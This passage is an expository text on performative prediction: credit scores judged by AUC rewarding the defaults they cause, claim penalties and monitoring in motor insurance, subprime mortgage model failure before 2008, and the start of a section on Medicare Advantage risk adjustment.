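Duarte and Fonseca show that a company that produces credit scores has a reason to limit the defaults its scores cause if it judges the scores by how accurately they forecast default. But if it judges them by how well they separate people who will default from people who won't, each default that a low score causes makes the score look better, so the company has no such reason.

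Credit scores are often judged by separation, partly because they only rank people, as *Credit Scores* (2024) points out. A score of 640, for example, isn't a probability of default. The paper compares a conventional score with a machine-learning model using the AUC (area under the curve), which measures ranking. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) uses the AUC and two other measures of separation.

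The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who repaid, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of 0.5.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 borrowers. If scores had no effect on anyone, 10 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would default. The score correctly ranks the second group as riskier and gives everyone within a group the same score. There are then 300 defaulters and 1,700 people who repay, which makes 510,000 possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer:

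- In 180,000 pairs, the defaulter is from the riskier group and the repayer is from the safer one, so the score has them in the right order.
- In 250,000 pairs, both people are from the same group, and these ties count as half.
- In the other 80,000 pairs, the score has them in the wrong order.

The AUC is (180,000 + 125,000) ÷ 510,000, or 0.60.

Now suppose the low score makes credit more expensive for the second group and raises its default rate from 20 to 25 percent. Fifty people who would have repaid now default. The score ranks the groups in the same order as before and contains no new information about anyone, but the same calculation now gives an AUC of 0.63. All 50 new defaulters had low scores, so their defaults count as successful predictions.

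Mean squared error moves in the opposite direction. As in the earlier lending example, a correct forecast of a default rate p still has an error of p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for the first group and 0.16 for the second, an average of 0.125. The 50 extra defaults raise the second group's default rate to 25 percent, which makes its outcomes harder to predict. Its error rises to 0.1875 and the average to 0.139, even if the scorer updates the forecast to exactly the new rate.

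A scorer that cared only about the AUC could gain more by exaggerating. Suppose the second group's default rate is 15 percent plus 0.4 times the forecast that lenders see, while the first group always defaults at 10 percent and has a correct forecast. The scorer could then choose among these forecasts for the second group:

| Forecast for second group | Default that follows | AUC | Mean squared error |
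|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.128 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.139 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.68 | 0.170 |

Only the middle forecast comes true. The bottom forecast has the highest AUC, although it is much too pessimistic and causes the most defaults. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not penalize an exaggerated forecast. The top forecast has the lowest squared error. It is too optimistic but causes the fewest defaults.

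A wider gap between the two groups' default rates raises the AUC, whether the score helps one group or harms the other. If a good score reduced default in the first group from 10 to 5 percent and the second group stayed at 20, for example, the AUC would rise to 0.67 and squared error would fall. But in Duarte and Fonseca's data, people with past problems responded to a small change in their scores, and people with clean records didn't. If the same is true of larger changes, a score will widen the gap mainly by increasing default among people with past problems.

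In practice, minimizing squared error should usually reduce default, because most groups of borrowers, even the newest cardholders in Mexico, default well under half the time. But it can increase default in a group where default is already very common.

A scoring company may cause defaults without intending to, and count them as correct predictions, if it tests its score against what happened to the people it scored. Suppose Ana would have repaid at an ordinary interest rate, but her score was too low, so she paid more for credit and defaulted. The company would count her low score as a correct prediction. A rival model that had rated her as safe would be marked wrong, even though it was right about her underlying risk. If the rival model is trained on the same records, it will learn to give people like Ana low scores.

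The same problem makes it harder to count a score's mistakes. *Credit Scores* finds that conventional scores place 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category for their probability of default, with more errors at the low end. About 22 percent of people with subprime scores default at rates typical of the better, near-prime category. If low scores cause some of the other subprime consumers to default, those people will seem to be in the right category, and the true share of mistakes will be higher than 41 percent. These hidden mistakes may also be more common in some groups than in others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that scores are less reliable for groups that lenders have historically underserved, mainly because their credit files contain less information.

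A lender that buys the score has different interests from the company that sells it. The lender can use a good ranking to decide whom to approve, but it loses money on each of the 50 extra defaults in the example. It may not be able to prevent those defaults by offering its own customers better terms, because the same score also affects what other lenders charge those customers. If the lender chooses between two scores by comparing their AUCs on past loans, it may pick the one that caused more of its losses.

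## How drivers respond to claim penalties and monitoring

When a motor insurer raises the penalty for making a claim, claims usually fall. The insurer's records don't show how much of the fall comes from careful driving and how much from drivers who pay for small repairs themselves. Lemaire calculated that Belgian drivers who planned perfectly would hide about 41 percent of their accidents. To measure what real drivers do, researchers need a penalty change unrelated to how people were driving and a kind of accident that is hard to hide, both of which a reform in China provided.

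### Steeper penalties in China

Nearly every car in China has compulsory liability insurance, which pays for harm to other people and their property. Most owners add voluntary policies, including collision cover, which pays for damage to the driver's own car when the driver is at fault. The regulator sets the experience-rating scale for all insurers, and in 2015 it began introducing a steeper scale for the voluntary policies. Under the old scale, a driver with one claim in the past year paid about 10 percent more than a driver with none. Under the new one, the difference was about 15 percent. The discount for three years without a claim grew from 30 to 40 percent, and drivers still lost all of it after a single claim. The scale for compulsory insurance stayed the same.

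The new scale reached 6 provinces and cities in June 2015, 12 more in January 2016 and the other 18 in July 2016. Li and Zheng (2024), in *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, used this rollout to compare places that had the new scale with places that did not yet have it. Anything that affected driving nationwide would have changed claims in both groups, so it shouldn't distort the comparison. Their data were a 5 percent sample of the country's motor policies over four years, with more than 7 million policies on about 1.7 million vehicles.

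Liability claims fell by 2 per 1,000 policies a month, or 28 percent. Collision claims fell by 15 per 1,000, or 52 percent.

The two figures differ because collision losses are easier to hide. A driver who scrapes a gatepost can pay for the repair without telling anyone, but one who hits another car has to agree on a payment with its owner, which takes time and may go wrong. The reform also left the penalty for a compulsory liability claim unchanged, so drivers had no new reason to avoid claiming. Li and Zheng therefore treat the fall in liability claims as a fall in accidents, equivalent to about 800,000 fewer multi-car accidents a year across China.

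Claim sizes support this reading. If drivers had started to hide small liability claims, the average remaining claim would have grown, but it hardly changed. The average collision claim, however, rose by about 690 yuan (roughly $100). The number of collision claims of up to 790 yuan fell the most, while the number in the largest quarter fell much less. Few drivers would pay for an expensive repair to protect a discount, so the fall in large claims probably reflects fewer accidents.

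Drivers with several past claims tended to drop collision cover when it became more expensive for them, and drivers with clean records tended to buy it. This change in who bought cover could have distorted the results, so Li and Zheng studied only people who bought it throughout the period. The results were almost the same when they included everyone.

### Splitting the fall between care and silence

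Li and Zheng attribute about 46 percent of the fall in collision claims to drivers not reporting accidents. They assume that accidents covered by collision insurance also fell by 28 percent. Claims fell by 52 percent, so unreported accidents would account for the remaining 24 of the 52 percentage points.

This subtraction gives the lowest estimate the figures allow of how much of the fall in claims came from drivers not reporting accidents. For every 100 collision claims before the reform, a 28 percent fall in accidents would leave 72. There were only 48 after the reform, so drivers must have stopped reporting a third of those 72 accidents. If they had cut their reporting by a third but had not changed how they drove, claims would have fallen by 33, which is 64 percent of the total fall. Reduced reporting therefore accounts for between 46 and 64 percent of the fall, depending on which change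 one counts first. Its share would be higher if drivers found it easier to avoid other cars than gateposts, because collision accidents would then have fallen by less than 28 percent.

A regulator that judged the reform by collision claims alone would have concluded that it prevented almost twice as many accidents as it did. Li and Zheng warn that this mistake can lead to a penalty that is too high, because hiding a claim saves society very little. Preventing an accident that would cause a 500-yuan dent saves the whole 500 yuan, but once the accident happens, the repair costs the same whoever pays. If drivers pay for their own dents, premiums fall, but those drivers lose about as much as other customers gain. Society saves only the cost of handling the claim, while drivers bear more of the risk they bought insurance to avoid.

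Li and Zheng estimate that the reform was worth 214 yuan ($33) per insured driver per year, after weighing the lost protection against the savings. About 126 yuan of this comes from the voluntary policies. The other 88 yuan comes from about 25 fewer compulsory claims per 1,000 policies a year, at roughly 3,500 yuan each.

The accident figures are more reliable than the welfare estimate. For the welfare estimate, Li and Zheng had to assume that competition makes insurers pass on their savings, take their main figure for how much drivers dislike risk from a study in Israel, and guess the value of the losses that drivers didn't report. But the estimate leaves out deaths and other harm that liability insurance doesn't fully cover, so Li and Zheng regard it as a lower bound.

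### How many accidents go unreported

Drivers can sometimes hide even liability accidents. Gong (2017), in *Ex Post Moral Hazard in Automobile Insurance Markets with Experience Rating*, studied China's compulsory liability insurance before the reform, using records of about 5,000 cars in a northeastern province from 2007 to 2013. New customers paid the full premium. The premium fell to 90, 80 and then 70 percent of that amount after one, two and three years without a claim, and any claim returned it to the full amount.

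If drivers don't report losses below a threshold, that threshold should be higher for drivers who would lose more by claiming. As expected, the smallest claim in the records was larger in the classes with bigger discounts, while the rest of the range of claims looked much the same.

To estimate the number of unreported accidents, Gong built a model in which drivers choose both how carefully to drive and which losses to report. The estimated accident rate was 11.9 percent a year and the claim rate 9.0 percent, so drivers did not report about 24 percent of their accidents. These were mostly small and accounted for only 2.5 percent of the value of all losses, or 5.9 percent excluding the largest 3 percent of losses. The estimates depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of losses. Gong could check this assumption against 856 claims, but not against the small losses that drivers never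 reported.

Removing experience rating in a simulation raised the accident rate from 11.9 to 19.8 percent, so the model also implies that experience rating makes drivers much more careful. Requiring drivers to report everything also raised the simulated accident rate, but only slightly, to 13.5 percent, possibly because more drivers would lose their discounts and then have less reason to drive carefully.

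Gong's result undermines Li and Zheng's use of liability claims only if the reform led drivers to hide more liability accidents. Drivers were already hiding some, but a constant rate of hiding would not affect the comparison. The rate may have risen, because compulsory insurance paid only up to 2,000 yuan for property damage, and a driver who caused more damage might have settled privately to avoid a claim on a voluntary policy. If many drivers did this, some of the 28 percent fall would also reflect unreported accidents. The average size of liability claims held steady, however, which suggests that this was uncommon.

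Gong also cites a Canadian study by Robinson and Zheng (2010), which found that drivers hiding accidents explained 25 to 45 percent of a reported decline in accidents between 1990 and 2005. That range can be compared with Li and Zheng's 46 percent because both are shares of a fall in claims, but Gong's 24 percent is the share of accidents that drivers hide under an existing penalty.

### Mixed results in France and the Netherlands

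Earlier researchers had no such reform to study, so they looked at how individual drivers behaved after a claim. In France, each claim multiplies the premium, which makes the next claim more expensive. A driver who responds to the penalty should therefore make fewer claims after an accident. But risky drivers tend to have more claims both before and after an accident, so researchers have to separate the effect of the last claim from lasting differences between drivers.

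Studies of whether drivers respond to claim penalties have had mixed results. *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet, 2003) found no evidence that French drivers responded. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* (Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour, 2013) found a response in France, but only among drivers with less than 15 years' experience. *Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008) found evidence of moral hazard in one Dutch insurer's records.

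Under China's compulsory insurance system, drivers have less incentive to avoid a claim just after making one, because they are back at the full premium and have less to lose. Gong found that a claim in one year raised the chance of a claim in the next by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for lasting differences between drivers.

An accident can also change how people drive for reasons other than price. Li and Zheng cite research showing that drivers become more cautious after a near miss. In France, this caution would look like a response to the higher premium, while in China it would make the response to the lost discount look smaller than it is. Studying a reform that changes the penalty for everyone, whether or not they have just had an accident, avoids this problem.

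Most of the earlier tests also counted claims, so even a clear response could have meant either that drivers were more careful or that they reported fewer of their accidents. The Dutch researchers also compared the sizes of drivers' first and second claims. Some drivers in that study withdrew claims after filing them. Gong considers these withdrawals the study's only direct evidence that drivers hid accidents, though they make up only a small fraction of claims.

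Claims fell in one Chinese city after a pilot reform raised penalties, but insurers had to start sharing claim records at the same time. Li and Zheng point out that the fall may overstate the effect of the higher penalties, because drivers could no longer escape a penalty by switching companies.

### What missing claims do to the next tariff

In Gong's model, drivers with a discount hide far more of their accidents than drivers without one. The table shows the model's results for each premium class.

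| Share of full premium paid | Accidents per 100 cars a year | Claims per 100 cars a year | Accidents hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.7 | 10.7 | 9% |
| 90% | 10.5 | 7.0 | 33% |
| 80% | 10.1 | 5.8 | 42% |
| 70% | 16.5 | 9.9 | 40% |

The bottom row is the least reliable. Gong had few claims from drivers in that class, and the model predicts more claims than the data show.

Drivers who pay 80 percent of the full premium make 46 percent fewer claims than those who pay all of it, but have only 14 percent fewer accidents. Most of the difference in claims comes from how many of their accidents the drivers report. An insurer that set a rating factor from claim frequency would choose 0.54, while a factor based on accidents would be 0.86.

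The error is much smaller if the insurer also models the size of claims, because larger average claims make up for most of the missing claims. Gong's estimates of the value hidden in each class imply a factor of about 0.82 for the total cost of claims, close to the 0.86 for accidents. But *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) notes that many insurers' algorithms predict only how often claims occur, because claim sizes vary so much. Those algorithms would still have the larger error.

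Retraining a pricing model on reported claims could make underreporting worse. If an insurer sees that drivers with clean records make few claims and gives them a bigger discount, those drivers have more reason to hide their next loss. Their reported claims then fall again, which seems to justify a still bigger discount. Insurers in China could not increase the discount themselves because the regulator fixed the scale, but an insurer that sets its own scale could.

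For other rating factors, the feedback can run the other way. Suppose young drivers have twice as many accidents as older drivers and pay twice the premium, so a claim costs them twice as much in future premiums. If older drivers hide losses below 279, as in the earlier bonus-malus example, young drivers hide losses below 558. If both groups have the same distribution of losses, older drivers report 76 percent of their accidents and young drivers report 57 percent. The insurer therefore sees only 1.5 times as many claims from young drivers and cuts their factor from 2 to 1.5. A claim now costs them less, so they report more, and the insurer raises the factor when it next retrains the model. With repeated retraining on claim frequency, the factor settles at about 1.66. This factor is performatively stable and matches the claims exactly, although young drivers still have twice as many accidents.

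A change in insurance rules can affect how many accidents drivers report without changing how they drive. *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* (Romero, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Missouri proposed to stop motor insurers from surcharging drivers who were not at fault, and to require actuarial justification for all rates by 2028. At present, a driver whose parked car gets hit may reasonably worry that reporting it will raise the premium. A ban would remove that worry, so claims from drivers who were not at fault might rise even if accidents did not. An insurer that combined records from before and after the change could mistake an increase in reporting for an increase in accidents. The later records should cover these accidents more completely, partly because insurers could no longer use those accidents to raise the driver's premium.

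### Drivers who agree to monitoring

An insurer can observe driving directly instead of relying on sparse claims. Jin and Vasserman studied a monitoring program at a large US motor insurer, using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and sometimes beeped when it detected behavior that would worsen the driver's score. Customers who joined got a small discount, averaging 4.6 percent in the three states studied most closely, and their score then affected their price at every renewal.

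Only about 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the program, and they were not typical. To separate how safely these customers already drove from the effect of being monitored, Jin and Vasserman compared their liability claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change over the same periods among unmonitored drivers. Like Li and Zheng, they used liability claims because drivers are less able to hide them.

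Drivers made 23 percent fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. The device was in the car for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30 percent. They found no similar change between later periods, when nobody was monitored, which makes it less likely that monitored and unmonitored drivers were already on different trends. They couldn't check the period before monitoring, because these were new customers.

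Improved driving under monitoring explained 64 percent of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers during the first period. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to join. An insurer that compared the two groups without separating these effects would overestimate how much the device improved driving.

The 30 percent reduction applies to people who chose monitoring. Those who refused may have known they would find it hard to change how they drive, so compulsory monitoring might achieve less. People may also have driven better because they knew someone was watching, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of the financial incentive.

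*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) used sensor data to study usage-based insurance, which bases discounts on recorded driving. After six months, customers braked hard 21 percent less often on average, but they didn't drive fewer miles. Braking was easier to change than the distance to work, much as texts were easier to change than calls in the Kenyan experiment. Less hard braking doesn't prove that accidents fell, since a driver could avoid braking hard either by leaving more room ahead or by driving through an amber light. Jin and Vasserman's claims data are stronger evidence about accidents, and suggest that monitored drivers did improve.

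### Pricing the driving that comes afterwards

If monitoring reduces a driver's claims by 29.5 percent, that driver will make about 42 percent more claims after the device comes out than during the monitored period (1 ÷ 0.705 ≈ 1.42). An insurer that treated monitored driving as normal would therefore charge too little for the years after monitoring ends.

Jin and Vasserman explain that the insurer dealt with this by comparing drivers' scores with their claims after monitoring ended, and setting renewal discounts accordingly. A driver who was careful for five months earned a discount only to the extent that people with similar scores had remained safer afterwards.

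The scores still predicted claims. In the first six months after monitoring, drivers who had completed the program made 22 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. When Jin and Vasserman divided them into five groups by score, the safest group made about 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers and the riskiest about 40 percent more.

Insurers can use later claims to correct their average prediction, but they still can't distinguish a naturally careful driver from one who was careful only while the device was in the car. If both get the same score, they get the same discount. Frankel and Kartik's model describes this problem, with a score that mixes a natural characteristic with the ability to game the score. The correction also depends on new customers trying about as hard as earlier ones did. A much larger discount might encourage more people to drive unusually well for a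 few months, which would make the same score less predictive of later claims.

The insurer wanted to learn how customers drive when they are not monitored, but most of the program's benefit to society came from safer driving during monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the program produced $13.30 a year in total benefits per driver, including drivers who did not join, and that 64 percent of this came from the safer driving. That benefit stopped when the device was removed, while the discount continued. Keeping the device in the car might have prolonged the benefit, but people disliked monitoring. The average customer would have needed to expect a gain of about $93 to accept monitoring.

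The insurer also had little reason to reflect everything it learned in its prices, because competitors couldn't see the scores. Completing the program lowered the renewal price by an average of about 7 percent, much less than the 22 percent difference in claims. Jin and Vasserman simulated what would happen if the insurer had to share the scores. Rivals would offer safe drivers better renewal prices, so the insurer would have less to gain from collecting the data. In the simulation, an insurer that kept the data private and chose its most profitable prices offered a 22.1 percent discount for joining. When it had to share the data, the discount was 8.3 percent, the share of all drivers in the market who accepted monitoring fell from 4.4 to 3.4 percent, and consumers were slightly worse off. The simulation assumes that rivals don't start programs of their own, which many US insurers have since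 done.

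## Subprime mortgage models before 2008

Lenders can respond to a pricing model, just as customers can. In the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, US mortgage lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, who priced them using a few reported facts. Default models fitted to older loans then badly underpredicted defaults on subprime mortgages, which are broadly loans to people with recent credit problems. Economists still disagree about how much lenders' behavior contributed to the error.

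Securitization means pooling many loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. The lender gets its money back at once, and the investors bear the loss if borrowers default.

### Why lenders stopped asking questions

Lenders securitized about 30 percent of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009) that securitization removed lenders' reason to collect soft information, which an outsider can't verify. For example, a loan officer may suspect that an applicant is about to lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated a house's value. Hard information, such as a credit score, is easy to document and pass on to a buyer of the loan.

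Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for a mortgage (the numbers are invented). Eighty are good risks, who default 5 percent of the time, and 20 are bad risks, who default 40 percent of the time. An interview costs $1,000 and shows which kind an applicant is. The lender loses an average of $30,000 on each loan to a bad risk, so interviewing all 100 applicants prevents an average loss of $6,000 each.

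If the lender sells 30 percent of its loans, chosen at random, it bears only 70 percent of those losses. Interviews then save it $4,200 per applicant, which is still well above their cost. If it sells 85 percent, interviews save it only $900 per applicant, so it stops interviewing and lends to everyone. Default among borrowers with this score rises from 5 to 12 percent, although the score summarizes their credit history as accurately as before.

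In Rajan, Seru and Vig's model, the lender skips interviews with borrowers even though investors expect this and pay less for the loans. The lender might do better if it could promise to interview everyone, but no buyer could check that it had. Unlike these investors, people who forecast defaults from old records are surprised by the results.

This is a version of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past economic data are an inadequate basis for policy because any policy would disturb them, as the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. A more elaborate model has the same problem if its data come from before the change. The mortgage case also resembles Goodhart's law, except that the credit score could lose its old meaning without anyone manipulating it.

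An experiment at one bank supports the mechanism. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied loan officers whom the bank had begun to pay according to how much they lent. The officers made 31 percent more loans and relied more on hard information when approving them. The approved loans' observable characteristics didn't change, but their default rate rose by 24 percent. The loans were also 15 percent larger, which may explain some of the increase in defaults, and the officers were responding to a bonus, not to loan sales. But the result shows that changing a lender's incentives can raise the default rate among borrowers with the same recorded features.

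### Testing an old model on new loans

Rajan and colleagues used a database that covered more than 90 percent of securitized subprime loans. They measured the share of the variation in interest rates that was explained by the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In their 2009 draft, that share rose from 3 percent in 1997 to 14 percent in 2000 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Lenders seem to have been relying less on information that these two figures leave out.

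Borrowers with the same credit score also began to pay more similar interest rates. The spread narrowed about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher scores. This fits the theory, because soft information matters most when hard information is poor.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) concluded that lenders came to set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors. They also found that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. A rate set from two reported numbers leaves out the judgment about the borrower that a loan officer can include after an interview.

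For the main test in the draft, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model predicted default within two years from the credit score, the relative size of the loan, the interest rate and other contract terms. They then applied it unchanged to later loans. The table shows the results; the predicted rate is calculated from the other two columns.

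| Year of loan | Predicted default | Actual default | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Predicted default almost halved between 2001 and 2004, partly because the average credit score rose from 611 to 639. In the model, a low interest rate is a sign of a safe borrower, and each percentage point off the rate cuts the predicted odds of default by about a fifth. Mortgage rates in general fell after 2000, so some of the drop in predicted default may reflect lower market rates rather than safer borrowers.

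The errors were largest where unreported information should have mattered most. For 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller among borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher. It was larger for borrowers who gave little or no proof of their income and assets, which left more for a loan officer to find out. With models refitted each year, the error for 2006 loans was 20.1 percentage points for these poorly documented loans and 9.8 for fully documented ones. The two kinds of loan were common in mostly the same zip codes, so local house prices probably don't explain the gap. But there was no significant gap for loans from 2001 and 2002, which the theory doesn't easily explain because securitization was already growing.

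Borrowers also contributed to the gap. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) found that most of the extra risk in poorly documented loans came from people who could have verified their income but chose not to. These borrowers were more likely to have exaggerated it. Exaggerating income is gaming, although a lender that planned to keep the loan would have had more reason to check.

As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000 using only loans from earlier years. The actual default rate was 11 to 12 percent, and the average error was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. So the later errors weren't simply the result of a model that always predicted badly. But the test doesn't show that securitization caused them, because much else about the housing market was also steadier in those years.

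Rajan and colleagues considered two other explanations. Securitization made funding cheaper, which could have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers knowingly. But lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, and the spread of rates at each score would have widened, but it narrowed. Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores before applying. Their scores should then have dropped soon after they got the loan, especially among people with low scores, where the model's errors were largest. But the researchers found that such drops were more common among people with high scores.

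### The fall in house prices

A homeowner who can't afford the payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan, unless prices have fallen so far that the house is worth less than the debt. In *Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis* (2017), Foote and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argue that analysts failed to foresee such a fall in prices. They split a forecast of mortgage losses into a forecast of house prices and a "default function", which gives each borrower's chance of default at a given level of home equity. Once prices fell, they write, defaults went much as mortgage researchers expected.

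Suppose a default function correctly gives a 5 percent default rate if house prices rise and 25 percent if they crash (again, the numbers are invented). An analyst who thinks a crash has a 5 percent chance will forecast a default rate of 6 percent. If prices crash, the forecast will be 19 percentage points too low, even though the analyst was right about how borrowers would behave.

The available data made this kind of mistake more likely. *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009) notes that the agencies rating mortgage securities relied partly on default rates from 1990 to 2000, when home prices were rising and few borrowers defaulted. Kojucharov, Martin and colleagues modeled investors who learn from such a record and come to believe that shocks hitting all borrowers at once matter little. Investors with that belief would have given the default levels of 2006 a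 probability of essentially zero. This explanation requires no feedback, because data from good years contain little evidence about bad ones.

To test how much house prices mattered, Rajan and colleagues gave their model the actual change in prices in the borrower's state over the next two years, information no forecaster had. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for the two worst years.

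| Model | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted with all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting helped a good deal, but the middle row overstates the improvement because the forecast for 2006 loans used two-year results for 2005 loans, which no lender could have had before 2007.

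Adding house prices removed 41 percent of the remaining error for 2005 loans and 60 percent for 2006 loans, but made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004. This is to be expected, because the national price index didn't fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Foote and Willen's theory implies that homeowners should rarely default while prices are rising. Rajan and colleagues suggest that some did because more than 70 percent of the loans carried a penalty for early repayment, which made selling more expensive, and because some owners had borrowed more against their homes.

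The remaining half probably overstates what house prices can't explain. The model was fitted to years in which prices mostly rose, so its estimate of a crash's effect was extrapolated from the difference between fast and slow growth. That estimate will be too low if defaults climb steeply once people owe more than their homes are worth. A state average also understates how far prices fell in the worst-hit neighborhoods.

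### Models that failed without private securitization

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) raises a different objection to the idea that securitization broke the models. Kiefer and Mayock examined mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Private companies had almost stopped securitizing mortgages after 2008, so newer models should have worked better if securitization had been the cause. But they found that models could still be very inaccurate when applied to loans from other years, whether the models used logistic regression, the traditional method, or random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

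Kiefer and Mayock argue that a feature such as loan size predicts default only through what later happens to the borrower, and that this link changes with the economy. For example, borrowers who made a small down payment in 2006 soon saw house prices fall, while those who made the same down payment in 2012 soon saw them rise. Kiefer and Mayock found support for such shifts in a long-running survey of household finances.

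These results show that default models can fail without private securitization, but securitization may still have done harm while it lasted. Lenders also continued to sell mortgages after 2008, many of them to Fannie Mae, which prices loans partly on credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The later period therefore doesn't reliably show what happens when lenders keep the loans they make.

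The two explanations lead to opposite advice about training data. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make forecasts worse because it mixes loans that lenders chose in different ways. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad times generally made logistic regression more stable, although it hardly helped random forests. Data from past recessions is useful to a lender that expects another one, but less so if loan officers have since changed the questions they ask borrowers.

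### What lenders and rating agencies optimized

Selling loans instead of keeping them gave lenders reason to care more about the sale price than about repayment. The price depended on the reported variables, so lenders came to seek loans that looked good on those variables and cost as little as possible to make. Investors wanted repayment, which the variables had tracked well while lenders were still turning away bad risks that the variables missed. Rajan and colleagues warn that bank regulators face the same problem if they use default models to decide how much capital a bank must hold.

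Rating agencies could have noticed the change, but they had little commercial reason to look for it. Whitmore (2014), in *Anticipating market model failure*, cites testimony to Congress that Standard & Poor's already had 92 percent of the market for rating home-loan securities, and that a better model would not have increased its revenue. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent and reduced its model's reliance on credit scores.

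Rajan and colleagues checked whether the rating agencies had expected the extra defaults earlier. The safest bonds in a mortgage pool have a cushion because other investors absorb the first losses. If the agencies had expected the extra defaults, they should have demanded larger cushions for the pools where the statistical model was most wrong, but cushion size was at best weakly related to the model's error.

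According to *Anticipating market model failure*, the models had predicted relative default rates well for decades, until competition pushed lenders into new strategies. That earlier success may have made the change harder to see. A model can keep ranking loans correctly while every group of loans defaults far more often than it predicts.

Some lenders had motives other than making loans look good to buyers. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2010) studied New Century, a large subprime lender that went bankrupt in 2007. In 2004, it suddenly began making many interest-only loans to people with high incomes and high credit scores. These loans were riskier than standard ones and depended more on house prices, to which the firm was already heavily exposed. Landier and colleagues think the firm was in trouble and gambling that the housing boom would continue. This could also have raised defaults among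 borrowers with good scores.

### How much of the failure was feedback

For loans from 2001 to 2004, the errors ran from 4 to 8 percentage points, and the lenders' response is the leading explanation. Falling house prices can't explain these errors, although the general fall in interest rates may explain some of them.

After refitting and adjusting for house prices, the remaining errors were about a third of their original size for 2005 loans and about a quarter for 2006 loans. The share due to lenders could be smaller, because the house-price adjustment was probably too weak. It could also be larger, because refitting would have absorbed some of the lenders' earlier changes, and because foreclosures push house prices down, so the crash was partly a result of the lending. Feedback was probably a substantial cause of the models' failure on these loans, but not the main one.

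Even the part due to lenders was only partly caused by the models. Rajan and colleagues attribute the growth in securitization to a surge in investor demand, at a time when the US Treasury had stopped issuing 30-year bonds. Pricing on reported variables determined which information lenders could ignore, but they could ignore it only because investors were buying so many of their loans.

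## Insurers' response to the Medicare Advantage payment formula

A pricing model can also set what an insurer receives. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private plans a fixed amount per member to cover that member's care. According to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, private plans had 34.9 million members in 2025, 55 percent of those eligible. Payments to the plans are projected to total $615 billion in 2026.

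If the government paid plans the same amount for every member, they would make the most money by attracting healthy people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, therefore pays more for members it expects to cost more, which is called risk adjustment.

### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

For each member, the plan receives

payment = base rate × risk score

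The base rate depends on the plan's bid and a local maximum. The risk score is the member's predicted cost relative to that of the average person in traditional Medicare. CMS calculates it by fitting a regression to the records of people in traditional Medicare, predicting each person's costs from their age, sex, a few other characteristics and the previous year's diagnoses. CMS then applies the regression to the diagnoses that private plans report for their members.

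The two sets of diagnoses aren't comparable. Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly by procedure, so they have little reason to record every condition. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people have a certain condition (the numbers are invented). They cost $14,000 a year each and everyone else costs $10,000, so the whole group costs $11.2 million. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the condition for only 200 of the 300. The regression compares those 200 people with the other 800, who cost $10,500 on average because 100 of them also have the condition. The formula therefore pays $10,500 for a member without the diagnosis and $3,500 more for a member with it.

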